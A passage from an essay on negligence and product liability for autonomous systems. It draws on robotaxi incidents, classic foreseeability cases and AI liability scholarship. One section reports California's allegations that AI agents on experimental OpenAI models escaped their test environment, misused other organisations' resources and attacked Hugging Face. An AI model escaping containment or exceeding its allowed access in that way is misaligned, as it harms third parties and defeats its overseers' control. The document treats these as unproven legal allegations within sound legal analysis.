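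Waymo eventually told the fleet to pull over and park, according to Smart Cities Dive. It then announced a software update to give the cars more information about regional power cuts. With that information, a car should need less confirmation at a dark signal. The update may not help in an earthquake, which could damage roads and phone networks as well as cut power. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal that regulators should now demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake.

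### The Cruise accident

The cars in San Francisco in 2025 waited too long for a person, whereas a Cruise car there in 2023 moved without waiting for one.

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a street against the pedestrian signal. The impact threw her into the path of an empty Cruise car in the next lane, which hit her at about 19 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later, it pulled forward about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 miles per hour, with her trapped underneath.

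Exponent, the consultancy that wrote the analysis Cruise filed, found no broken sensor or software fault that could have contributed. The fallback responded as designed to a wrong diagnosis. The software located the impact using tracking data from the moments just before it. The woman was so low and close that the relevant lidar sensors could pick up only her raised leg, and the software recorded a collision at the side of the car. The programmed response to this collision was to pull over, rather than make the emergency stop that a frontal collision would have triggered.

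The car was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to stop. But a map error mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not register the position as valid and the car drove on. It stopped again only because its wheels were turning at different speeds, which triggered a separate fallback designed for mechanical trouble, not for detecting a person. Without that fallback, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

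Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should have waited briefly for them and stayed still until it had located everyone nearby, including anyone underneath it. He suggests that Cruise may have chosen to make its cars pull over quickly because people had criticised them for blocking traffic. He also thinks a safety supervisor in the car could have prevented the dragging, although how much blame a supervisor should bear when an intervention fails is a separate question.

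Exponent concluded that the car might have been unable to avoid hitting the woman even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision with her. Koopman, using Exponent's calculations, says the car could have stopped in time if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. But they agree about what came next. Exponent wrote that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

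Whether a car should wait for remote staff depends on what has happened, so a designer who reads only about the Cruise accident or only about the power cut might choose the wrong rule for the other situation. After a collision, a car that moves may crush someone, so even a long wait can be worthwhile. At a traffic light darkened by a power cut, the car has a workable rule for crossing, and a long wait may block an ambulance.

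### Evidence of what a designer could have done

Cruise filed a recall of 950 cars on 7 November 2023, five weeks after the accident. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the regulator's summary of its investigation, quotes the company's statement that with the new software the car "would have remained stationary". An injured person's lawyer would want to use that statement, because many US courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm.

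A fix made after an accident shows that engineers who knew about the accident could prevent a repetition, but not that careful engineers would have thought of the fix beforehand. In US federal courts, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally stops claimants from using later repairs to prove that a product was defective, although a court may admit evidence of those repairs to show that a precaution was feasible if the maker disputes that it was.

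The safeguards a company already had before the accident may matter more. Cruise's software included an emergency stop, and its collision system treated any unidentified object as a possible pedestrian. Cruise could have used the emergency stop after every impact that might have involved a person, wherever on the car it seemed to occur. The company could reply that its cars would then have blocked traffic after many harmless bumps, and a court would have to weigh that disruption against the danger of moving. Waymo was likewise able to park its fleet during the power cut, so the argument there would be about how soon it should have done so.

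A claimant could also point to a published detector that the maker chose not to install. The maker might answer that results on recordings do not show that the detector would work in its cars, or that constant false alarms would have caused other crashes. That answer is stronger if the maker tested the detector and kept the results.

A detector also creates evidence. If the log records an alarm three seconds before a crash, the claimant will ask why the car kept driving. The engineers may have had a good reason to set the car to ignore single alarms, if only 1 in 530 was real, but by the trial everyone will know that this alarm was real.

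## What the law counts as foreseeable

Warning signs are easy to spot after an accident, so courts try to correct for hindsight by asking what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated. A company whose engineers never thought of a danger must therefore persuade the court that careful engineers would not have thought of it either.

Engineers sometimes use "foreseeable" in a narrower sense. *Towards Computational Foreseeability* (Kraus, Boggess and colleagues, 2025) describes how manufacturers simulate particular events, derive limits for variables such as speed and location, and count events within those limits as foreseeable. If a ball rolls into a quiet street and nobody has simulated a child running after it, this method treats the child as unforeseeable. A court would almost certainly disagree, because any driver should expect a child to follow the ball.

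### Duty, breach and the extent of liability

Foreseeability can affect a US negligence claim at three stages, which Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, examines with AI agents in mind.

The first stage is duty. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), a railway guard dislodged a passenger's package. It contained fireworks, which exploded and injured Helen Palsgraf, who was standing some distance away. New York's highest court held that the railway owed her no duty, because the guard could not have foreseen any danger to a person in her position. A dissenting judge thought that everyone owes a duty to everyone else, and that foreseeability matters only in deciding how far liability extends. Some states, including Arizona and Wisconsin, have since stopped considering foreseeability in deciding duty, but most still consider it. The choice matters in practice because the judge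 decides duty and can dismiss the claim before a jury hears it. Juries usually decide the other two stages.

The jury decides breach, the second stage, by considering how likely harm was, how serious it might have been, and what precautions were available. The exact injury that occurred does not matter at this stage. Abungu borrows an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends drive home equally drunk. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They were equally negligent because they exposed other people to the same range of dangers.

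Courts often express this comparison as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a $200 sensor would remove a 1-in-1,000 chance that a robot causes a $500,000 injury. P × L is $500, so leaving out the sensor is careless.

Kraus and colleagues propose using the same formula to calculate whether an event was foreseeable. In their example of the child in a quiet street, they put the burden of slowing down at 28,000 and the expected loss at 1,162,965, so they class the accident as foreseeable. On a busy highway, where a sudden stop could cause another crash, they put the burden at 1,878,000 and the expected loss at 868,190, so they class it as unforeseeable. But the highway figures show only that stopping would have been too dangerous, since a driver might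 foresee the accident and still be right not to brake hard.

The third stage is the extent of liability, which American lawyers call proximate cause. The jury asks whether the injury was the same general kind of harm the defendant should have foreseen. A claim can fail here because the type of injury was unforeseeable, the chain of events was too strange, or the injured person was outside the area of foreseeable danger.

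### The kind of harm and how it happens

Three British decisions, still widely taught, show how much depends on what a court means by a "kind" of harm.

In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), a ship's crew carelessly spilled furnace oil in Sydney Harbour, and the oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding. Molten metal ignited floating cotton waste, the oil caught fire, and the wharf burned. The trial judge found that the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water, but could have foreseen that it would foul the wharf, which it did. The Privy Council, which heard the final appeal, held that the foreseeable fouling did not make the operators liable for the fire, because fire was a different kind of damage.

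The same fire was held to be foreseeable in a second case, which the owners of ships damaged in it won in 1966. The shipowners presented different evidence from the wharf's owners, whose case had failed because the fire was found unforeseeable. This time the trial judge found that a competent ship's engineer would have regarded fire as possible, though unlikely. The Privy Council held that a reasonable person would not have ignored even a small risk that was so easy to avoid. The wharf's owners had a reason not to argue that the fire was foreseeable, since their own workers were doing the welding.

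In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys took a lamp inside. It fell into the hole, the paraffin vapour exploded, and the younger boy, aged eight, fell in and was severely burned. The explosion was unforeseeable, but a reasonable person would have foreseen that a child might burn himself on a lamp. The House of Lords allowed the boy's claim because burns were a foreseeable kind of injury.

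In *Doughty v Turner* (1964), a factory worker knocked an asbestos-cement cover into a bath of molten chemicals at about 800°C. A minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned a man standing nearby. Nobody at the factory had reason to know that the heat would make the cover release water, which turned to steam. The falling cover might foreseeably have splashed someone, but the English Court of Appeal treated the eruption as a different danger and rejected the injured man's claim.

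*Hughes* and *Doughty* are hard to reconcile. Both claimants suffered foreseeable burns through an unforeseeable chain of events. One difference is that the lamp was already a known danger, whereas the cover seemed dangerous only at the moment it hit the liquid. But the judges in *Doughty* could have described the harm simply as burning by hot liquid, which would have given the injured man a much better case.

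The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law by the American Law Institute, offers a way to choose how to describe an accident when judging whether it was foreseeable. Under section 29, defendants are liable only for harms that result from the risks that made their conduct wrongful. In the commentary's example, a hunter hands a loaded gun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. The hunter is not liable for the broken toe, because handing her the gun was careless because it might be fired, not because it was heavy. When an accident fits several plausible descriptions, the commentary leaves the choice to the jury's common sense.

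### One accident described three ways

Suppose a robot is carrying linen through a hospital at night when its warning light reflects off a foil balloon that has drifted out of the children's ward. The robot's learned policy misidentifies the reflection as an oncoming trolley, so the robot reverses to make room. It knocks down a patient walking behind it, who breaks her hip and sues the robot's maker.

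| Description of the harm | Could a careful maker have foreseen it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A robot mistakes its own light in a drifting balloon for a trolley and reverses into a patient | Almost certainly not | The claim fails |
| A robot misreads a reflection, moves when it should stay still, and injures someone | Perhaps, if engineers knew that shiny surfaces confuse its sensors | The result depends on the evidence |
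| A moving robot hits a patient | Yes | The claim passes this test |

The maker's lawyer will argue for the first description and the patient's lawyer for the third. Section 29 limits their choice by making the description depend on what the maker did wrong. If the maker carelessly left out a rear sensor, the danger was that the robot might reverse into someone for any reason, so the third description fits and the balloon is irrelevant. If the maker's only mistake was failing to test the robot near shiny surfaces, the second description fits better. If its only mistake was installing a battery that could overheat, the patient loses, because a broken hip from a collision is not among the risks that made the battery dangerous.

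Section 29 in effect groups harms that the same precaution would have prevented, just as engineers can group road conditions that call for the same response. The method works only if the patient can identify something the maker did wrong, which takes more than showing that robots foreseeably hit people.

### The argument that autonomous machines defeat the test

Some legal scholars doubt that foreseeability can work for autonomous machines at all. Rachum-Twaig (2020), in *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?*, asks how the law should construct liability when actions are "almost inherently unforeseeable". Karnow (2013), in *The application of traditional tort theory to embodied machine intelligence*, suggests that negligence and strict liability are both probably insufficient to hold companies liable for truly autonomous robots, because foreseeability lies at the heart of tort law. Erdélyi and Erdélyi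 (2019), in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, summarise Karnow's reasoning, which one can set out in steps:

1. The law holds people liable only for harm that they could reasonably have foreseen.
2. An autonomous robot works out for itself how to act.
3. The robot and its surroundings are both complex, and they affect each other in ways that are not proportional, so a small change in one can have a large effect on the other.
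4. Nobody can therefore foresee what the robot will do.
5. Nobody can therefore foresee the harm it will cause.
6. No person or company is therefore liable for that harm.

Machine learning supports the second step. *The Foreseeability of Human–AI Interactions* (Kowert, 2017) compares machine learning to coaching rather than programming. Abungu reports that Yaniv Benhamou and Justine Ferland extend the conclusion to breach, arguing that if nobody can predict how a system might cause harm, nobody can know which tests or safety measures would be enough to prevent it.

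The move from the fourth step to the fifth is the weakest, because harm can be foreseeable even when the behavior that causes it is not. A parent cannot predict what a toddler will do with a box of matches, but can easily foresee a fire.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, has a version of the argument that avoids this objection. It concerns emergent behaviour, which arises from the way a system's parts interact. In 2018 he imagined a hybrid car that experiments with ways to save fuel. The car learns that it runs more efficiently if it starts the day with a full battery, so it runs its petrol engine overnight in the garage, and the fumes kill everyone in the house. The makers would have foreseen crashes, but probably not poisoning. If emergent behaviour can cause a kind of harm that nobody considered, describing the harm more generally may not help the victims.

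The injury in this example may be easier to foresee than it seems. Running an engine in a closed garage is a well-known way to kill people, so once the designers let software decide when to start the engine, they could have asked when it must never do so. The car's reason for starting the engine is surprising, but after *Hughes* a claim can still succeed when a foreseeable kind of injury happens in an unforeseeable way. The example would be a stronger case of unforeseeable harm if the danger itself were new to science, as the reaction in *Doughty* was to the people at the factory.

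### Is a foreseeable category enough?

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, rejects the argument that negligence law cannot be applied to unpredictable machines, because a defendant need only have been able to foresee the category of harm, not the precise harm. Developers know that their systems will sometimes make errors, and they can usually tell what an error might lead to, such as a collision or a wrong diagnosis. Herbosch compares relying on an AI system to taking any other risk, where the court asks whether the risk was reasonable. A company is not negligent merely because its system makes a mistake, just as a doctor is not negligent merely because a patient dies.

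According to Abungu, Gabriel Weil wants courts to hold developers liable if they could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if not the specific harm.

Herbosch's reply assumes that current systems are "weak" AI, limited to specific tasks with readily identifiable dangers. He concedes that a future "strong" AI might behave in ways that make even the category of harm unpredictable, and he expects the distinction to blur as agents learn to do more kinds of work. A robotaxi still fits the description of weak AI well, because nearly all the harm it can do involves traffic. A general-purpose agent that can write software, send messages and spend money fits less well. Its developer may still be able to list the main dangers, but the list is much longer and a court could be less confident that it is complete.

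### Unpredictability as a design choice

Abungu agrees with Herbosch and Weil that unpredictability should not defeat a claim, and gives the further reason that opacity and unpredictability result from developers' choices.

Abungu's argument starts with how engineers simplify problems. In an example from Andrew Selbst and colleagues, the designer of a coffee machine treats water and beans as inputs and coffee as the output, and leaves out where the beans come from. AI developers similarly specify the result they want and let training find a way to produce it. They could use more transparent methods, such as written rules or simple decision trees, but usually reject them because they are less accurate or harder to scale. They also choose to let a system act without approval for each step. Abungu argues that a company that has accepted unpredictability in return for better performance should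 not be able to use that unpredictability as a defence.

One objection is that some opacity comes from the difficulty of the task, not from the developer's preferences. Abungu finds this persuasive but incomplete, because developers could reduce the opacity considerably by giving more thought to what they leave out. A second objection is that companies spend heavily on research into how their models work. Abungu replies that they mostly do so after choosing the opaque design, and treat understanding as secondary to performance. A third is that the whole industry uses these methods, but US courts have long held that common practice can still be careless.

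The argument is strongest where a transparent method would have worked. A simple decision tree probably could not drive a taxi through San Francisco, so the realistic alternative to an opaque robotaxi may be no robotaxi. If the opaque system also crashes less often than human drivers, it may be the careful choice. But the developer also decided whether to put it on public roads, how much to test it and where to let it drive. Those decisions are easier to criticise than the decision to use a neural network.

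Abungu would use the argument to change only the duty stage, and only in personal injury claims against developers of highly autonomous agents. States handle this stage differently. Courts in Oregon effectively presume that harm was foreseeable, and Abungu would not change their approach. Courts in Iowa and Nebraska presume a duty but can set it aside for policy reasons, which Abungu would permit only in extraordinary cases, such as a threat to national security. Courts in New York look closely at the facts of each case. Abungu would instead have them recognise a standing category of foreseeable harm that covers any personal injury from the misuse, malfunction or misalignment of a developer's agent, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what people intended.

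Suppose a surgical scheduling agent wrongly gives a heart patient low priority, and the patient dies. In a court that looks closely at the facts, the developer could argue that nobody could have anticipated this particular interaction between the agent and the hospital's data, and the judge might then dismiss the case. Under Abungu's proposal, the death falls within the category, so the family can argue before a jury that the developer was careless.

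The proposal may help claimants less than it seems to. Abungu accepts that a claim can still fail at the third stage if the harm happened through an unexpected chain of events, and a developer would argue this about the heart patient. Abungu trusts juries to weigh this fairly because they already decide complicated scientific cases and do not appear to disadvantage claimants systematically. But no one has yet seen how juries treat many claims of this kind.

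### When the category covers everything

Few, if any, injuries by an AI agent seem to fall outside Abungu's category, so a critic can fairly object that the test would not rule out any claims. Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating, legal scholars whom Abungu discusses, make a related objection to removing foreseeability from duty. They argue that making people pay for harm they could not foresee will not lead them to take more care, because they do not know what to guard against.

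Abungu replies that foreseeability would still count at the two later stages, and that the prospect of liability might encourage general precautions such as more transparent designs. The second point is plausible, because a developer who cannot predict a specific failure can still test more widely, limit what the system may do, or make it easier to stop.

When courts define harm broadly, the dispute moves from whether the defendant could foresee the harm to whether it took reasonable care. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball flew out of a ground and hit a woman in the road. The club could foresee this, since balls had left the ground about six times in 30 years. It still won, because the chance of hitting anyone was so small that a reasonable club could ignore it. Similarly, everyone can foresee that a robotaxi may hit someone, but that alone does not make the company careless, since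 the only certain way to prevent it is to keep the cars off the road. The injured person has to name a reasonable precaution that the company failed to take.

A broad category of foreseeable harm therefore does not make companies liable for everything, because liability still depends mostly on breach. That may be a better test, since it is easier to give a definite answer about what the company should have done than about how to describe what happened. But relying on breach means that unpredictability can still hurt claimants, because if an expert cannot explain why the machine failed, it is harder to show which precaution would have prevented the failure.

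Companies may also have an incentive not to find out how their systems could cause harm. Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that people cannot instinctively predict harmful AI behaviour, because it differs from human behaviour in unexpected ways. How much anyone can foresee therefore depends largely on how diligently companies test their systems, and Rane thinks they currently have little reason to be diligent. Negligence law partly corrects for this by holding companies to what they should have known, but a claimant relying on that rule has to show what the missing test would have revealed.

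### After the first accident

An accident that was once unforeseeable may become foreseeable when the danger is known. *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954) concerned two patients paralysed by an anaesthetic at an English hospital in 1947. The hospital had stored the glass ampoules of anaesthetic in disinfectant, which seeped in through cracks too fine to see. The medical profession learned of this danger from a textbook in 1951. The Court of Appeal held that the hospital had not been negligent, because judges must not look at a 1947 accident "with 1954 spectacles". Lord Justice Denning added that a hospital that continued the practice after the warning could not complain if a court found it negligent.

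Companies that run fleets learn faster than hospitals did in 1947. When one robotaxi fails, its maker can study the recording and knows that every car with the same software may share the fault. After Waymo's first recall over closed freeway lanes, the company would have struggled to argue that the autumn incidents were unforeseeable, however unusual the circumstances. A competitor might have struggled too, since the recall report was public.

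The parties can still argue about how similar the two incidents have to be. Suppose the hospital robot's maker had already recorded that a robot reversed into a wall after seeing its own light reflected in a window. The maker could argue that the earlier incident involved neither a balloon nor a patient. But a careful company would probably have responded by fitting a rear sensor or testing the robot with reflections, and either might have prevented the patient's injury. The earlier incident is relevant, despite the different details, because it gave the maker a reason to take such a precaution.

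In *Isaacs v. Huntington Memorial Hospital* (1985), after a gunman shot a doctor in a hospital car park, the Supreme Court of California held that harm can be foreseeable even if nothing similar has happened before. It reasoned that requiring earlier similar incidents would be unfair to the first victim, who would always lose. The same court was more cautious about expensive precautions in *Ann M. v. Pacific Plaza Shopping Center* (1993). It held that a landlord need not hire security guards unless crime was highly foreseeable, which a claimant could rarely prove without earlier similar incidents. Someone injured by a new kind of machine failure might similarly find it easier to argue for a cheap sensor than for withdrawing the whole fleet.

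### A trading program in an abnormal market

Courts have had few chances to decide what the makers of an autonomous system should have anticipated. Singapore's Court of Appeal considered a similar question in *Quoine v B2C2* in 2020, although that case concerned a contract rather than an injury.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange where B2C2 traded using a computer program. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords without updating one of its own programs, which then stopped placing orders, and very few orders were left on the exchange. Meanwhile, Quoine's system was forcing some customers to buy ether, a cryptocurrency, to cover their debts, and almost all the remaining offers came from B2C2. B2C2's program sold them about 309 ether at roughly 10 bitcoin each, some 250 times the going rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

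Quoine argued that the trades were not binding because the buyers had made a fundamental mistake about the price and B2C2 knew it. Since a program does not know anything, the court had to decide whose knowledge counted. The majority considered what the programmer knew from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had set the price of 10 bitcoin as a fallback in case the program lacked enough market data. The judges asked whether he knew, or should have known, that anyone accepting this price would be acting by mistake, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. They found that he did not, so Quoine had broken its contract. Lord Mance dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he considered it obvious that something had gone badly wrong.

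The programmer had anticipated that data might run short, but not the failure that caused this shortage. In a negligence case, anticipating the general problem might have been enough to make extreme trades foreseeable. B2C2 won because the contract rule required the programmer to know that the person on the other side would be making a mistake, not just that the program might one day trade at a strange price.

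The majority's approach would be harder to apply to a learned policy. The judges stressed that B2C2's program was deterministic and that a person had chosen the price for a reason he could explain in court. If the program had learned to ask for 10 bitcoin by itself, the programmer might have had no beliefs about that price. A court could then ask only whether he should have expected the program to make extreme offers, which is much closer to the question in negligence. Lord Mance's approach would avoid this difficulty because it does not depend on what the programmer thought.

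### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over a cyberattack in July, when hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight.

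California also alleges that OpenAI knew its models "do not behave predictably". The two claims are compatible, because a company may be unable to predict what its agents will do next and still have good reason to expect that some will do damage. The state in effect describes the harm by category, as Herbosch recommends. It alleges that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. If so, the company would find it hard to call this category of harm unforeseeable, even though these agents could do far more than the narrow systems Herbosch had in mind.

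The state also relies on earlier incidents, alleging that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had left the test environment and were misusing other organisations' resources. If the state can prove this, it will have strong evidence that the attack was foreseeable, because the earlier events closely resemble it. California also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure is of limited use because the state does not specify how many of these incidents came before July, and later ones could make only future attacks more foreseeable.

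OpenAI responded in a statement to the broadcaster CNBC, quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). The company said it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. It added that the state seemed to be singling it out over a problem "identified by every major AI lab".

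That last point could work against OpenAI on foreseeability. If every major laboratory had identified the problem before July, a careful company would have known about it. If the point also shows that nobody had found a better way to contain such agents, it could help OpenAI argue that it took reasonable care, which is a separate question, though common practice would not settle it. The improvements that OpenAI lists came after the attack, so they are weak evidence of what it should have anticipated.

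The case may never produce a ruling on foreseeability in negligence. California is suing under its laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, so it does not have to prove negligence. The state is asking for a court order against the practices, repayment of money people and organisations lost, and civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Abungu's proposal would not apply, since it covers only personal injury. The lawsuit is at its earliest stage, and its allegations are unproven.

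## When unexpected behaviour makes a product defective

A product liability claim starts with the product rather than the company's conduct, which is what a court judges in a negligence claim. An injured person can therefore win if the product was defective, even if the engineers were careful. But Herbosch points out that AI systems are inherently imperfect, so a harmful error does not necessarily mean that the system was defective. When a robotaxi fails in conditions that nobody thought about, the court has to decide whether the car was defective or was an acceptable product that happened to fail.

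### Manufacturing, design and warning defects

A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its design, like a car that leaves the factory with a cracked sensor. The maker is liable however carefully it ran the factory. A design defect affects every unit, because the design itself is not safe enough. A warning defect is a failure to give reasonable instructions or warnings about a foreseeable risk.

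It is not obvious whether a badly trained policy is a design defect or a manufacturing defect. Herbosch describes two ways to define the product. The broad definition includes the training process, which makes poor training data part of the design. The narrow one includes only the finished numbers and operations that turn inputs into outputs. Training data are then like a raw material, and bad data, like weak steel, would be a manufacturing defect. The narrow definition would help injured people a great deal, because they would not have to show how the maker could have designed the product better.

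Herbosch finds the case for treating inadequate data as a manufacturing defect compelling, though no settled case law supports it yet. The argument is strongest when the data are wrong. If a contractor labelled a thousand flooded roads as dry, for example, the resulting policy departs from what the company intended. Failures under distributional shift usually involve missing data and look more like design defects, because a company whose recordings were accurate but contained no floods got the policy that its plan would produce.

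Warnings can do little to protect people outside the car. According to Herbosch, a developer has to warn the people who use a system or oversee its deployment, not the person it injures. A robotaxi company that builds and runs its own cars would have no separate operator to warn, and a pedestrian would not see the warning. Warnings matter more when a maker sells cars to drivers who must supervise them, as in *Benavides v. Tesla*.

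### What an ordinary user expects

Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would reasonably expect. The Supreme Court of California restricted this test in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) to accidents that ordinary users can judge from everyday experience. For other accidents, the jury has to weigh the risks of the design against its benefits.

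A robotaxi that drives into a flood probably fails the test, because passengers know what deep water is and expect a taxi to keep out of it. They would find it harder to judge whether a car should stop at once or pull over after a side impact, which Cruise's software had to decide in 2023. The answer depends on what the sensors can detect and how often pulling over prevents a second crash.

The test is therefore hard for makers to meet when a machine fails at something people find easy, even if it rarely fails. Jurors would expect a car to avoid a wall with a picture of a road on it, but the learned driving models drove into one in simulation. The maker could reply that consumers cannot reasonably expect perfection, and Herbosch notes that neither of the design tests requires it. But if the maker has told the public that its cars are much safer than human drivers, it may have raised the expectations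 that the jury applies.

### Risk, benefit and a different design

Many states compare a design's risks with its utility. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the injured person has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. California law is more favourable to claimants. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Being unable to explain why a learned policy failed therefore tends to weaken the claimant's case under the *Restatement* and the maker's defence under *Barker*.

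The dispute over how to describe a risk also affects what counts as "foreseeable". Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, favours general descriptions, as Herbosch does, even when an AI system pursues goals other than the ones people gave it. Lior thinks the damage from a simple malfunction will usually be foreseeable. This part of the test is easy to satisfy for a robotaxi, because everyone foresees collisions, but finding the alternative design is harder.

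Suppose that a fleet's policy mishandles deep water on fast roads, and that this will injure someone about once every four years, with an average loss of $2 million. The expected harm is $500,000 a year. These invented figures compare three alternatives:

| Alternative design | Yearly cost | Yearly harm prevented | Worth adopting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More flood scenes in training | $400,000 | $300,000 | No |
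| A novelty detector that stops the car at every alarm | $600,000, mostly from needless stops | $450,000 | No |
| Keeping cars off fast roads in heavy rain | $200,000 in lost fares | $400,000 | Yes |

The claimant needs only one alternative that passes, so which one she chooses may decide the case. Adopting one alternative can also change how much harm another would prevent. Once the company keeps its cars off fast roads in heavy rain, only $100,000 of expected harm remains, and the additional training would prevent about $60,000 of it.

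More training data is the obvious remedy to suggest, but it is hard to prove that it would have worked. An expert who thinks a saw needed a guard can build one and try it, whereas testing the claim that a policy needed more flood scenes may require retraining it with the company's data and a great deal of computing. Even one successful result might not be enough proof, since D'Amour and colleagues found that models differing only in their random seed can behave differently in unfamiliar conditions. Herbosch adds that a victim may have to show that it was reasonable to anticipate and test for the particular crash, and that testing for every possible crash may be impossible or far too expensive.

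A detector is easier to demonstrate on recorded scenes, but the claimant has to account for its false alarms. She might do better to propose that the car slow down, rather than stop, when the detector raises an alarm.

A narrower domain avoids many of these problems, because it works even if nobody understands how the policy fails. Waymo introduced such restrictions later on the day of the San Antonio flood, so it could hardly call them impractical. It could argue that deciding where to send a car is part of running a taxi service, not designing the car, but that argument is weak if the car's own maps and software enforce the restriction. A better argument is that people who cannot get a robotaxi in the rain will travel with human drivers, who may be more dangerous, and the calculation should include that risk.

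Herbosch notes that the alternative could also be a better interface for human oversight, or even a product without AI. But Herbosch adds that a product without AI is probably not a reasonable alternative if it lacks the advantages that made the AI product worth having. A claimant who argues that the company should have used human drivers would therefore probably lose.

### Why a later fix is not proof

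US courts generally ask whether the design was defective when the maker supplied it, before the engineers could learn from the accident. A later software version is therefore not necessarily a good example of an alternative design, even though the company has built it and knows that it works.

The federal rule that keeps out most evidence of later repairs is also meant to encourage companies to make them. If courts treated every update as an admission of a defect, a company might delay an update until its lawsuits were over. But not all state courts exclude this evidence. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the Supreme Court of California held that the state's version of the rule does not apply to strict product liability. A California jury may therefore hear about the new software, though it still has to decide whether the old version was defective.

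An earlier version of the software can be better evidence of an alternative design. After Waymo's August 2025 release, the feature that kept its cars out of the way of priority vehicles made them drive past stopped school buses, which it had not done before. If one of the cars had then hit a child, the family's lawyer could have named the previous release as the alternative design. Waymo could not have called that design impossible, because most of the fleet had been running it weeks before. The company might have answered that the new release made the cars safer in other situations. The lawyer could then have proposed keeping the new release's predictions and changing only how the cars responded to them.

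The dates also matter for machines that receive updates. If a fix is ready in May and a car still running the old software injures someone in July, the claimant can argue that the company was slow to install it. That claim does not depend on what anyone knew when the car first went into service.

### Defects in recall law

Federal recall law also uses the word "defect", but for a different purpose. When a manufacturer decides that its vehicles have a defect that creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, it must notify NHTSA and the vehicles' owners and provide a remedy, even if nobody has been injured. Rivers reports that Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eleven times in the autumn of 2026 without a collision or an injury, yet the company recalled the fleet.

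In a recall case brought by the government, a significant number of failures in normal use can also establish a defect, even if nobody has identified the engineering cause. A federal appeals court held this in *United States v. General Motors* (1975), a case about truck wheels that broke. The rule suits learned policies well, because a regulator can count how often cars enter closed lanes without knowing which of a policy's many parameters are responsible.

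Someone suing for compensation has to show that the defect caused her injury. A recall of 4,488 cars for entering closed lanes would not help a passenger whose car hit a lamp post on an open street. Even if her car had entered a closed lane, the recall would not prove that a reasonable alternative design existed. A maker can also be liable without a recall, because a jury can find a design defective even if the regulator has taken no action.

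### A fleet's record and one person's injury

Waymo's best defence in many design-defect cases may be that its cars crash less often than human drivers do. Rivers reports the company's claim that its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes.

Some outside evidence supports this. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo et al., 2024) compared liability insurance claims from 25.3 million miles of driverless travel by Waymo's cars with those expected from human drivers. Waymo's cars had two bodily injury claims, against about 26 expected, a reduction of 92 per cent. Two is a small number of claims, but if the figure of 26 is exact, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 72 to about 99 per cent, so even the low end is a large reduction. The study was only partly independent, because researchers from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re wrote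 it. It also predates Waymo's public freeway service, so it cannot show how the cars handle closed freeway lanes.

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, argued in *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) that courts should give such figures great weight. Cars with the same operating system drive in the same way, so a fleet resembles a single driver with a very long record. A jury can judge the operating system by its performance over all the fleet's miles, rather than only by the moments before a crash, as it must with a human driver. If testing shows that the system is at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles, and the maker warns consumers about the remaining risk, Geistfeld would not treat a crash by a fully functioning car as evidence of a defective design. The maker would remain liable for broken hardware and programming errors.

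A practical advantage of this approach is that the average includes the people whom the present design has saved, none of whom will appear in court. This matters because a change that prevents one accident may cause others. A car that stops more readily, for example, may get hit from behind. A jury that sees only the injured person may in effect order a fix that makes the fleet more dangerous.

The injured person can reply that the failure that hurt her does not show up in the average. Suppose human drivers would have had 100 serious crashes over the distance a robotaxi fleet drove, one of them in a closed lane, and the fleet had five, three of them in closed lanes. The fleet had 95 per cent fewer serious crashes overall but three times as many in closed lanes. If the company could have prevented those three crashes cheaply, without causing others, the 97 crashes it avoided elsewhere do not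 excuse its failure to do so, just as a surgeon with an excellent survival rate is still liable for carelessly leaving a sponge in a patient.

She can also question Geistfeld's distinction between a fully functioning car and a programming error. If a car follows written rules, engineers can compare what it did with what the rules were meant to make it do, but a learned policy often has no such specification for a rare condition. If a car using a learned policy drives into deep water, one could call the event a malfunction or the normal operation of an imperfect design, and under Geistfeld's approach that choice could decide who wins.

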